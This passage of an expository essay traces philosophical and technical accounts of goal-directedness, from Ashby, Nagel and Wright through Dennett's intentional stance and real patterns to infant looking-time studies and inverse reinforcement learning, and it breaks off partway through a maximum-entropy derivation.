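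The law also limits how much a regulator can do with the information it receives. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in a given second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, for a total of 2,000. Identifying which dangers are present takes only 10 bits a second, so the nerve has more than enough capacity, though the insect could still lack a useful response to some of the dangers.

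### What stays constant

Suppose the gun has five aims but a crooked sight, so that every shot lands one position to the left of the aircraft. The outcome is constant, so if we count only the number of different outcomes, this gun does as well as one that always hits. Conant and Ashby used a measure of this kind for their theorem, defining successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes (a measure of how spread out they are) as low as possible. They knew that this can differ from reaching a target, and listed "the outcome is in the set of good outcomes" as a separate criterion.

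When Ashby discussed living things, he likewise specified a set of acceptable outcomes, such as the body temperatures an animal can survive. He treated choosing the target as separate from the regulator's work. If a regulator can produce any outcome despite disturbances, then a controller who tells it which outcome to produce has complete control. An account of regulation can therefore be correct without explaining why a system has one target rather than another.

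Whether behavior counts as constant also depends on which variable we look at. Ashby's example is a searchlight that follows an aircraft. The beam sweeps through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, but its angle to the aircraft stays at zero. Similarly, a driver on a winding lane keeps turning the wheel while the distance between the car and the verge hardly changes. In these cases we look for the goal by finding the variable that stays constant while the others change. But several variables may stay constant together, and a constant variable may not be the intended goal. The crooked gun keeps a constant distance from the aircraft, although its user presumably wants to hit it.

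There is good evidence that Ashby used Sommerhoff's work. In 1956 he matched Sommerhoff's terms with his own one by one, adding "If I am not misinterpreting him", and recommended Sommerhoff's book to readers who wanted to extend the theory. The index to Ashby's journals lists entries from 1958 to 1963 under *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, including one summarised as "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation". The 1970 paper adopts Sommerhoff's scheme and cites him. This doesn't show that the law of requisite variety came from Sommerhoff. Ashby proved it by counting, and linked it to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

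### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers turned the same idea into an account of goal-directedness that did not mention common causes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, credit Richard Braithwaite with proposing in 1953 that plasticity distinguishes goal-directed behaviour. A system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the same goal under different circumstances, from different starting points or by different means. For example, a torpedo can find its way to a ship whether it is launched from the south or the west.

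Braithwaite's criterion is easier to apply than Sommerhoff's because it needs only the starting points and the results. But plasticity alone is a weak requirement. Lee and McShea point out that something wandering at random along a line or over a plane will eventually reach any given goal unless a boundary or a repelling force prevents it, so it would count as plastic if eventually reaching the goal were enough. They later replaced the yes-or-no question with a measurement.

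Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, developed what he called the system-property view in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and then in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). On this view, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts work together. It shows plasticity, and it also shows persistence, returning to its course towards an outcome after something pushes it off. For example, a torpedo may turn towards the noise of passing whales and then go back to chasing the ship. *Biological Finality in the Philosophy of Life and Organisms* (Ramellini, 2015) quotes a summary by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a system directed towards a result is disposed to vary its behaviour as that result requires, over some range of surroundings.

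Nagel's main example was the proportion of water in human blood, which is about 90 per cent. Your kidneys remove more water when you drink a lot and less when you sweat. A change in one part of the system would alter the proportion, but other parts change so as to restore it. The goal is the normal proportion, which the body can maintain after very different disturbances.

Nagel thought this account had an advantage over Mayr's view that an inner program makes a process goal-directed. A program controls the knee-jerk reflex, he argued, yet we do not usually think of the reflex as having a goal. He also argued that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program inside them, so our judgement must rest on something else. Okasha rightly finds this second argument unconvincing. We can recognise water without knowing its chemical composition, but its composition may still be what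 makes it water. Similarly, plasticity and persistence could be good evidence of a goal without being what a goal consists of.

Another objection, made by Douglas Ehring in 1984, is that Nagel's account cannot handle impossible goals, because it requires a system to be able to adjust itself to achieve its goal. Scientists looking for an element that doesn't exist may try one method after another, which looks like persistence and plasticity, but none will succeed. Treating "trying another method" as the outcome would misdescribe what the scientists want.

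### The ball in the bowl

The best-known objection to these accounts is that they count too many things as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom from any starting point inside the rim, and returns there after a push. It seems to show both plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone would say the ball is trying to reach the bottom. The same objection applies to anything that settles into a stable equilibrium, including the pendulum that Taylor used as a counterexample to Rosenblueth and Wiener.

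At first, the ball seems to satisfy Sommerhoff's definition too. We can treat the push as the coenetic variable, the ball's displacement as the circumstances, and the force back towards the bottom as the response. A harder push sends the ball further up the side, where the slope is steeper and the force is therefore stronger. The response and the circumstances always vary together, and the ball always ends up at the bottom.

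Nagel dealt with this by also requiring the controlling variables to be independent of one another. Setting aside the organisation that makes the system goal-directed, each variable must be able to take any value in its range, whatever values the others have at that moment. Okasha traces the requirement to Sommerhoff and reports that Nagel called it "orthogonality". The gun meets it because the laws of mechanics allow a gun to point at position 2 while the aircraft is in position 4, so the gunner can aim wrongly. Kidneys can also go wrong in this way. In diabetes insipidus, they remove large amounts of water even when the body is short of it.

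The ball's variables do not seem to be independent, because in a given bowl, a given displacement always produces the same force back towards the bottom. The force cannot be wrong for the displacement, so nothing needs to match the two. On Nagel's account, the ball's return is therefore a consequence of simple physical laws and is not goal-directed.

This works only if we treat the bowl as fixed. On a flat table, displacing the ball produces no restoring force, and on an upturned bowl the force pushes the ball further away. The link between displacement and restoring force therefore depends on the bowl's shape as well as on gravity. Likewise, once we treat a thermostat's wiring as fixed, the room's temperature determines whether the heater is on, so the heater cannot give the wrong response either. To count the thermostat as goal-directed but not the ball, we have to treat the wiring as organisation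 that could have been different and the bowl as part of the background.

There may be a good reason to treat the ball and the torpedo differently. Lee and McShea explain Nagel's verdict by saying that the torpedo has an internal mechanism made of several parts that respond to one another, and the ball does not. That difference is real, but if it is what matters, the independence requirement is no longer what separates the two cases. An observer would also have to look inside the system and decide what counts as a part.

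Simple physical systems can have several interacting variables too. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, compares a bathtub with the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. Suppose water runs into a bath at 10 litres a minute and drains at half a litre a minute for each centimetre of depth. The water settles at 20 centimetres, where it flows out as fast as it flows in. If you add a bucketful, the greater depth raises the pressure, and the bath drains faster until the level is back at 20. This is negative feedback, but people wouldn't ordinarily say that the bath has the goal of staying 20 centimetres deep.

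The governor has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. Weinberger argues that negative feedback doesn't distinguish the governor from simpler stabilising processes. The engine settles at a slightly different speed when its load changes, just as the bath settles at 24 centimetres if someone turns the tap up to 12 litres a minute, so the governor doesn't hold the speed constant, although textbooks often say it does. Weinberger thinks it is more accurate to say that the governor matches the steam supply to the engine's load.

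This makes it harder to identify a goal by looking for what stays constant. A test that requires a perfectly constant speed excludes the governor, but a test that allows a little variation will probably also count the bath as goal-directed, unless it adds a requirement about what the device is for or how it works.

Another way to exclude the ball is to ask whether reaching the outcome takes work. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, distinguish "terminal" states, which things reach spontaneously and where change stops, from "target" states, which a system has to work towards against its spontaneous tendencies. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in a terminal state, and so is tea in which the sugar has completely dissolved. A living body is not, because it has to keep working to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings.

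The distinction is helpful, and it revives the 1943 paper's condition that purposeful behaviour must be active. But doing work isn't enough to make a system goal-directed, because a firework also does work against gravity while it burns, regardless of what is above it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon add that a goal-directed system reaches a target state because that state benefits someone or something. That excludes the firework, but an observer now has to find out who or what benefits, and can't do so by counting recoveries.

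One could also count the ball as a very simple case of goal-directedness, as Rosenblueth and Wiener could have counted the pendulum. Di Paolo (2006) noted in a lecture that we may regard a stable system as blindly obeying its nature or as showing great skill in returning to equilibrium. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes says that Nagel used the resemblance between stability in mechanics and persistence in organisms to argue that teleological explanation is not unique to biology. Counting the ball makes goal-directedness easy to measure, because a very simple system can then have a low score instead of zero.

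### Desire and explanation

Even a perfect test for the ball would not show where a system's goal comes from. Mayr complained in 1974 that feedback only makes goal-seeking more precise. In a passage that Ramellini quotes, he pointed out that the naval officer who fires a torpedo chooses the target ship, not the torpedo itself. In 1976, two philosophers published quite different accounts of what makes an outcome a goal.

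Andrew Woodfield started from human desire. In his account, which Okasha summarises, our core concept of pursuing a goal involves wanting to achieve it. We extend the concept to anything produced by an inner state that is sufficiently like wanting. This accounts for the search for a nonexistent element, because people can want things that don't exist. It also accounts for the cat at the mousehole, which may be waiting because it wants a mouse, even though it would eat cream if someone offered it. Woodfield needs no independence requirement to exclude the ball in the bowl, because the ball has no inner state that resembles wanting.

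The difficult cases are the ones in between. Nagel objected that the genetic material in a tadpole, which perhaps represents the frog it will become, does not resemble a desire in any useful sense. Okasha agrees, since growing into a frog is not much like deliberately pursuing something. But this counts against Woodfield only if the tadpole's development really has a goal, as Nagel assumed. Woodfield could reply that people who attribute a goal to it are thinking of the tadpole as if it were a person. The torpedo raises the same question, and Woodfield's account gives no exact measure of how closely its targeting mechanism must resemble a desire.

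Larry Wright looked instead at why the behaviour occurs. On his account, a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. Suppose a rat presses a lever because pressing it has produced food. If the lever stops producing food, the rat will press it less and eventually stop. Its pressing depends on the connection with food, so it presses for the sake of food.

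The ball does not satisfy this condition. Rolling down the side tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but that is not why it rolls. It would still roll down if the bottom had a large hole in it and the ball could no longer come to rest there. Wright can therefore exclude the ball without first deciding whether the bowl is part of its organisation.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan asked how strong the tendency has to be. Ramellini does not think this is a serious problem, since even a diseased heart works for the sake of survival, only less well. Ehring's bird of prey, which usually only wounds its victims, is a better test. The bird probably attacks as it does because such attacks sometimes provide a meal, so the second half of Wright's account gives the right answer. The search for a nonexistent element remains a problem, because no behaviour tends to find one.

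Wright's "because" can also refer to more than one kind of cause. In 1973 he discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He held that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which one can check with artificial lights. He took the function of the movement to be maintaining their oxygen supply, but Okasha corrects the biology, saying that the movement probably helps the plankton avoid predators, which hunt more easily in bright water. The plankton's goal is then a certain level of light if "because" refers to what makes them move now, but avoiding being eaten if it refers to why the behaviour evolved.

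A lamp over the tank can answer the first question. If the plankton sink when the lamp comes on, even with no predators in the water, they are responding to light. To find out why this response evolved, a biologist would need evidence about which plankton survived.

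## 1971 to 1991: Dennett's intentional stance

To find out what a cat at a mousehole is waiting for, an observer has to compare how well different goals predict its behaviour. Dennett built his account of belief and desire on predictions of this kind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" here has the philosophical sense of being about something, as a belief about cheese is, rather than the everyday sense of "deliberate".

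### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's main example was a computer that plays chess. Its opponent can try to predict its next move in three ways.

From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to predict its move, following the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it.

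From the design stance, the opponent ignores what the machine is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Someone who knew the program could work out its next move by following its instructions. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that we predict alarm clocks in this way, usually without knowing whether they contain a spring or a battery. But by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

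An opponent who takes the intentional stance assumes that the machine has the goal of winning, has information about where the pieces are, and will choose the best move it can. The opponent then predicts the machine's move by looking for the best one.

Each extra assumption adds a way to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and also if a weakness in the program leads it to pick a poor move. We can predict what a flooded computer will do only from the physical stance. Dennett saw no conflict in using all three stances on the same machine. An opponent will want the intentional stance, a programmer the design stance and a repairer the physical stance.

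Even a good intentional prediction often leaves several moves possible. Dennett thought that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are sensible. If there are 36 legal moves and the machine will choose one of the six sensible ones, a random guess among those six is right one time in six, compared with one time in 36 for a random guess among all the legal moves.

### Ascribing beliefs and desires together

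*True Believers* sets out the procedure. First, you decide to treat the system as a rational agent. Next, you work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have on the same grounds. Finally, you predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

Dennett gave rules for deciding which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. An observer credits the system with believing the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. People in a room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but they normally don't, because they have no use for it. The observer also credits the system with basic desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and then with desires for whatever it believes to be a means to these.

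Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. Following the rules, we attribute to it beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat and to avoid danger, so we predict that it will go right. We don't need to know anything about its brain or training.

We can't infer beliefs and desires one at a time, because each is evidence for the other. A man standing under a tree probably thinks it is raining if he wants to stay dry, but his standing there suggests that he wants to stay dry only if he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett avoided this circle by assuming that creatures generally believe and want what they ought to, since natural selection has favoured those that do. An observer can then ascribe a whole set of beliefs and desires at once and judge the set by how well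 it predicts behaviour.

This makes failure much easier to explain. If the mouse goes left and meets the cat, an observer who identifies goals with outcomes has to say the mouse was after the cat. Dennett's observer first asks whether the mouse failed to see the cat. Likewise, the scientists searching for an element that does not exist want to find it and falsely believe it is there, so their search makes sense although it cannot succeed. A torpedo that chases a decoy can also have a ship as its goal, if we are willing to say it has mistaken the decoy for a ship. Dennett required a special explanation for each false belief, for example that the decoy sounds like a ship.

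Dennett used a visual illusion to argue that outcomes alone are not enough to predict what a system will do, even when it has been trained to produce them. Suppose we reward a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of lines distort how long the lines look. We expect him to pick the one that looks longer, but the illusion would not affect him if training had simply taught him to pick the longer one. An observer who counts only correct choices will record that he does worse with arrowheads, whereas one who ascribes to him a belief about length can predict which mistakes he will make.

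The freedom to add false beliefs is also a danger, because an observer could use it to rescue any hypothesis. For this reason, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that talk of beliefs and desires was empty. Dennett answered with a prediction that could fail. He said that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians to multiply seven by five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. But he agreed with Skinner that such predictions cannot be the foundation of psychology, because they assume rationality without explaining it. A theorist who says that part of the brain reads a signal is assuming intelligence in the same way. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, and the theorist must still describe a mechanism that handles the signal without a reader inside.

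Dennett's observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as it makes mistakes. If the corrections become too cumbersome, the observer switches to the design stance. Dennett left this decision to the observer's judgement. Formal versions of the stance from 2018 onwards use a calculation instead.

### Thermostats and lecterns

In 1971, Dennett said only that we can treat a chess computer as if it had beliefs. By 1981, he held that any system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This seems to count some very simple systems as believers, such as a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

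Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case. He argued that nothing in its mechanism has to do with heat in particular, since with different attachments the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It is therefore too generous to allow it even about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. The most it can believe is that something is too much one way or the other.

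Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat by giving it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It could also choose its fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, so we have more reason to say that its beliefs are about the heat in this room. Dennett found no point between the thermostat and a person at which genuine belief begins.

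We gain nothing by treating a lectern in the same way. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew that, and chose the belief and desire to fit. We could do the same for a stone lying in a field. When we ascribe beliefs and desires to the mouse, however, we learn where it will go.

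This way of excluding the lectern depends on what the observer already knows, which is a problem for classifying the thermostat. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior well from its wiring. If the test is whether the stance lets the observer predict anything new, the thermostat is an intentional system for its owner but not for the engineer.

### The charge that goals depend on the observer

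The philosopher Robert Nozick extended this problem to people. He asked Dennett to suppose that Martians much cleverer than us could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than engineers need it to predict thermostats. If having beliefs and desires means being easiest to predict from the intentional stance, we would have them from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

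Dennett had partly invited this objection. In 1971, he had said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to predict it. In 1981, he admitted that his wording had sometimes suggested that belief depends on the observer. He replied that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would work if we did is an objective matter.

He also argued that if the Martians saw only particular movements, they would not know that many different movements can have the same effect. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. The market would have responded in the same way if he had placed the order in any of countless other ways, or if another broker had placed it.

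In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human hear a woman on the phone tell her husband to buy wine on his way home with his boss, and they compete to predict what will happen next. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating the paths of all the vehicles involved, including one that the husband's car narrowly avoids by braking five miles from the house. The human does not need to know about the near miss, because someone who wants to get home will usually brake and then drive on.

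The human's prediction therefore depends on the kind of persistence that Nagel described. Dennett wrote that such patterns absorb physical perturbations. The intentional stance works as a way of predicting behaviour partly because people reach many of their goals despite disturbances.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what it means for such a pattern to exist. He began with six pictures, or frames, each made of ten rows of 90 dots. A program prints each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black. This produces five black squares, but random noise gives some dots the wrong colour. The noise ranges from 1 per cent in frame D to 50 per cent in frame F.

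Listing the colour of every dot reproduces any frame exactly and takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the exceptions may take fewer. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett called a series random if nothing shorter than the full list would reproduce it. He held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The description may include any number of exceptions as long as it remains shorter.

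Dennett did not calculate the lengths, but we can estimate them. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits to state and the number of exceptions takes 10. We could then give the position of each exception in 10 bits, which is enough to distinguish up to 1,024 positions. We could use fewer bits by numbering every possible set of that many exceptions and sending only the number of the right set. For nine exceptions, this takes about 70 bits instead of 90. The table gives the total length in bits under each method.

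| Frame | Noise | Exceptions | Giving each position | Numbering the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 150 | 130 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 960 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,310 | 785 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 3,030 | 878 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,560 | 955 |

The numbering method describes every frame except F in fewer than 900 bits, so the squares are a real pattern in the other five, even in frame E, where a third of the dots are wrong. Frame F has so many exceptions that the pattern is gone, and stating the rule wastes bits. With the first method alone, we would have found a pattern only in frame D, so failing to find a short description does not prove that there isn't one.

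Frame E passes by only 22 bits, and would fail if the rule took 80 bits to state instead of 50. A larger frame would pass clearly, because we state the rule only once while the saving grows with the number of dots. Later philosophers have tried to make the criterion more exact. In *Real Patterns and Indispensability*, for example, Suñé and Martínez derive one from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one piece of data when given another.

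When we apply the criterion to behaviour, the goal is the rule and the system's mistakes are the exceptions. A list of a hundred left-or-right choices takes 100 bits. If the mouse heads for the cheese four times in five, someone who expects this and knows where the cheese is can encode the list in about 72 bits on average. This is the same logarithmic score that MacDermott and colleagues use, converted to bits. If this hypothesis about the mouse takes 20 bits to state, it is worth stating for a hundred choices, where it saves about 28 bits, but not for ten, where it saves only about 3.

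Dennett's 1991 criterion does not exclude the lectern, however, because it compares a description only with the full list of data. "It wants to stay at the centre of the world" is much shorter than a list of where the lectern was at every second of the day. But "it stays put" is shorter still, so to exclude the lectern, we have to compare the best description that mentions a goal with the best one that does not. For a thermostat, that comparison would be close, since "it turns the boiler on below 20 degrees" is about as short as any description of what it wants.

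The goal makes an enormous difference for a chess computer. Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, which he had already used briefly in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Life runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and every other cell will be off. Under these rules, patterns of cells can form a computer that could play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

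Anyone with enough patience could predict every cell perfectly, because the physics of this world is fully known. But an observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can predict their behaviour by looking for a good move. This prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but it avoids calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The example improves on the reply to Nozick, because the short description of the cells as playing chess exists even for a Martian who doesn't need it.

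Two observers may also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on a simple pattern like the one in frame E and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes mistakes only 5 per cent of the time but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich if they choose their odds sensibly, and Dennett saw no need to say that one of them is wrong.

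Dennett took the same view of beliefs and desires. If two interpretations of a person predict equally well, and better than any others, there may be no further fact about which is correct. He thought such ties would hardly ever happen with people, because an interpretation has to fit so much behaviour, just as a long coded message is unlikely to have two unrelated solutions. But a mouse on a small grid shows an observer much less behaviour, which is why Rajcic and Søgaard could find several goals that fit it equally well.

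Dennett called his position "mild realism". It was milder than the realism of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if a matching pattern of structures exists in the brain. It was stronger than the view of Richard Rorty, who thought the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder. Dennett's argument establishes that, once we have chosen the data, the goal and a way of measuring description length, how well the goal describes the behaviour is a matter of fact. It doesn't show that a system has a single goal of its own, and he did not claim that it did.

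### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that two systems could behave in exactly the same way even though only one was intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own. If he was right, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system thinks, and having beliefs requires more than being predictable from the intentional stance.

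*True Believers* suggests a reply to Block, though it does not discuss his machine. Dennett argued that his criterion, although it mentions only behaviour, severely limits what a believer can be like inside. A thermostat that could recognise shivering people and shop for fuel would need much more complicated machinery than an ordinary one. He also pointed out that a small increase in what a system has to deal with can make a simple design many times more complex. If a person makes 20 remarks and each could be any of 1,000, Block's machine has to store replies for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different sequences. A brain could not work like that. Dennett concluded that the brain must use a more economical way of representing the world, perhaps something like a language, though he considered this far from certain.

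This is a good reason to think that anything we actually meet that talks like a person is not using Block's method. It does not refute Block, whose argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. It also helps little with very simple systems. On the mouse's small grid, a table with two entries, "cheese left, go left" and "cheese right, go right", behaves exactly like a mouse that wants cheese and never misses. Any score that uses only their behaviour on that grid must be the same for both.

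### Dennett, cybernetics and Charles Taylor

Dennett had studied cybernetics before he wrote about the intentional stance. In his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, he used cybernetic ideas to explain how a brain could control behaviour. In a section on feedback, he quoted Wiener's descriptions of a patient with tabes dorsalis and another with purpose tremor, and compared the tremor to an engine whose governor overcorrects.

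Dennett did not think that feedback could explain everything about purpose. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram had proposed that the nervous system contains units that test for a mismatch, act, and test again until the mismatch disappears. For example, a person hammering a nail keeps going until the head is flush with the wood. Dennett objected that such a unit can perform any function, so something else must determine which one it performs. He thought that in brains, inherited pain and pleasure signals do this, and that evolution has connected these signals to useful responses. Mayr later made a similar point about the torpedo.

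The thesis also disputes *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), in which the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor defended teleological explanation. (Richard Taylor, who attacked the 1943 paper, was a different philosopher.) Charles Taylor held that a teleological explanation relies on laws under which an event happens because some end requires it. He added that an action is directed to a goal under the agent's description of that action, so only conscious beings, in the sense of beings that have thoughts about things, can act.

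Dennett rejected this addition. He argued that an animal's movement can be exactly what the situation requires without the animal describing it, just as a computer can generate prime numbers without knowing that it is doing so. Only the person who explains the movement needs a description. Natural selection can produce movements that serve an end that nobody had in mind.

Dennett's own example was a dog that refuses to cross thin ice to fetch a steak. A scientist with complete information about the dog's brain could predict every signal in it without mentioning steak or ice. But to explain why the dog's behaviour is appropriate, the scientist would interpret one signal as meaning that there is a steak, and others as a warning to stop. The scientist supplies these meanings, and the dog's brain works without them. Dennett later made a similar point about the Martians, who could predict the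 stockbroker's every movement and still miss the pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour.

Dennett revised the thesis into his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), which has a section called "Goal-directed Behaviour", according to the contents list of a later edition (Dennett, 1999). In his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), he recalled that Taylor's "pioneering book" had suggested to him the "centralist" approach, which looks for the basis of meaning in the brain's inner organisation. This recollection, made fifty years later, would be weak evidence by itself, but in the thesis Dennett quotes Taylor at length and argues with him point by point.

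The thesis therefore connects Dennett directly to both Wiener and Charles Taylor. Its bibliography does not list Rosenblueth, Ashby, Sommerhoff, Braithwaite or Nagel, so it gives no sign that he built on their definitions of goal-directedness. *Intentional Systems* does not mention Wiener or Charles Taylor. In it, Dennett introduced the stance using chess programs and compared it to game theory and economics, which also predict what people will do by working out what would be rational.

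## 1995 to 2018: Inferring goals from observed behaviour

Dennett thought we predict one another's behaviour by assuming rationality, but he did not formalise the assumption or the prediction. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether babies make the same assumption. Computer scientists soon developed algorithms that infer a goal from behaviour.

### Infants and the barrier

Babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect. In a habituation study, an experimenter repeats an event until the baby loses interest, then changes something and measures how long the baby looks. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1993) used this method with one-year-olds in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, which the journal *Cognition* published in 1995.

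The babies watched an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. The experimenters then removed the barrier. In one test the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The babies looked longer at the jump, although a preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the unfamiliar straight path. Babies who had first seen the circle jump when no barrier was in its way did not look longer at the jump.

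This suggests that the babies expected the circle to reach its goal by the most efficient route available. Looking times can't show how the babies represented the goal, or whether they credited the circle with thoughts. Gergely and colleagues argued that the babies identified the goal from the "equifinal" structure of the movements, meaning that different movements led to the same end. Braithwaite called this plasticity. The babies therefore seem to have used equifinality to identify the goal, and an assumption of rationality to predict the next movement.

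The paper takes its title from Dennett and cites his 1987 book, but the babies could have used a simpler version of his strategy, which Gergely, Csibra and colleagues called the teleological stance. It relates an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation, such as walls, without ascribing beliefs or desires. An observer who knows any two of the action, goal and constraints can infer the third. For example, a baby who sees the circle jump on its way to the large circle can infer that something is in the way.

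Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, illustrate the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. "To get to the other side" is a teleological explanation, while "It wanted to be on the other side" refers to a state of mind. They argue that children first use teleological explanations and later extend them to include beliefs and desires.

The extension is needed to explain mistakes. Suppose the circle jumps because it hasn't noticed that the barrier is gone. The teleological stance considers only the real constraints, so an observer using it can only judge the jump inefficient. An observer using Dennett's intentional stance can predict the jump by ascribing to the circle a false belief that the barrier is still there.

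### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent learns a policy that maximises the total. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem. They started with an agent's behaviour and tried to extract the reward function, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. This can be useful because people often find it easier to demonstrate a task, such as driving, than to write a reward function for it.

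Some reward functions fit any behaviour. Suppose a mouse receives a reward of 7 at every step, whatever it does. Over ten steps every policy earns 70, so every policy is optimal, including the one the mouse follows. A reward of zero at every step also makes every policy optimal. These reward functions are useless for predicting what the mouse will do because they are consistent with anything it might do.

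The first papers in the field looked for the reward function under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). If cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, a mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1 per trial, compared with 0.5 for one that turns at random. Under a constant reward the difference is zero, so this method picks the cheese reward. The size of the rewards has to be limited, since multiplying them all by ten would also multiply the difference by ten.

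This doesn't help with a mouse that heads for the cheese only four times in five. If the mouse values the cheese at all, turning away is a mistake, so its policy is not optimal. The policy is optimal only if both directions are worth the same to the mouse, so an observer who assumes perfect rationality would have to conclude that it doesn't care about cheese.

Other ambiguities are less serious. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that changing the scale of a reward function never changes which policy is best. But two reward functions may also match in every situation the observer has seen and differ in others, like Rajcic and Søgaard's rival hypotheses about the mouse's goal.

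Inverse reinforcement learning could have arisen without Dennett. Before Dennett published his first paper on intentional systems, the economist Paul Samuelson had derived preferences from choices by assuming rational behaviour, in 1948, and the engineer Rudolf Kalman had asked when a control system is optimal, in 1964.

### The soft-optimal policy

To infer the goals of an agent that makes mistakes, an observer needs a rule for how often the agent will make each mistake. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derives such a rule from a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Jaynes recommended using the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what we know, which is the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add an assumption.

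Ziebart and colleagues applied this to sequences of actions. Their entropy is "causal" because the forecast of each action uses only information the agent could have had at the time. A single choice has no later information to exclude, so we need only the ordinary entropy of the action in a given situation.

Suppose a mouse can take one of three paths, which lead to two pieces of cheese, one piece and none. Over many trials it averages 1.5 pieces per trial. The table shows three policies that would produce this average.

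| Policy | Two pieces | One piece | None | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the empty path | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Never takes the middle path | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.56 |
| Highest entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.90 |

To derive the last row, let *pᵢ* be the probability of path *i* and *Uᵢ* its utility, here the number of pieces. We want to maximise the entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, while keeping the average at 1.5 and making the probabilities add up to 1. The standard method is to add a term for each condition, multiplied by an unknown number (a Lagrange multiplier):

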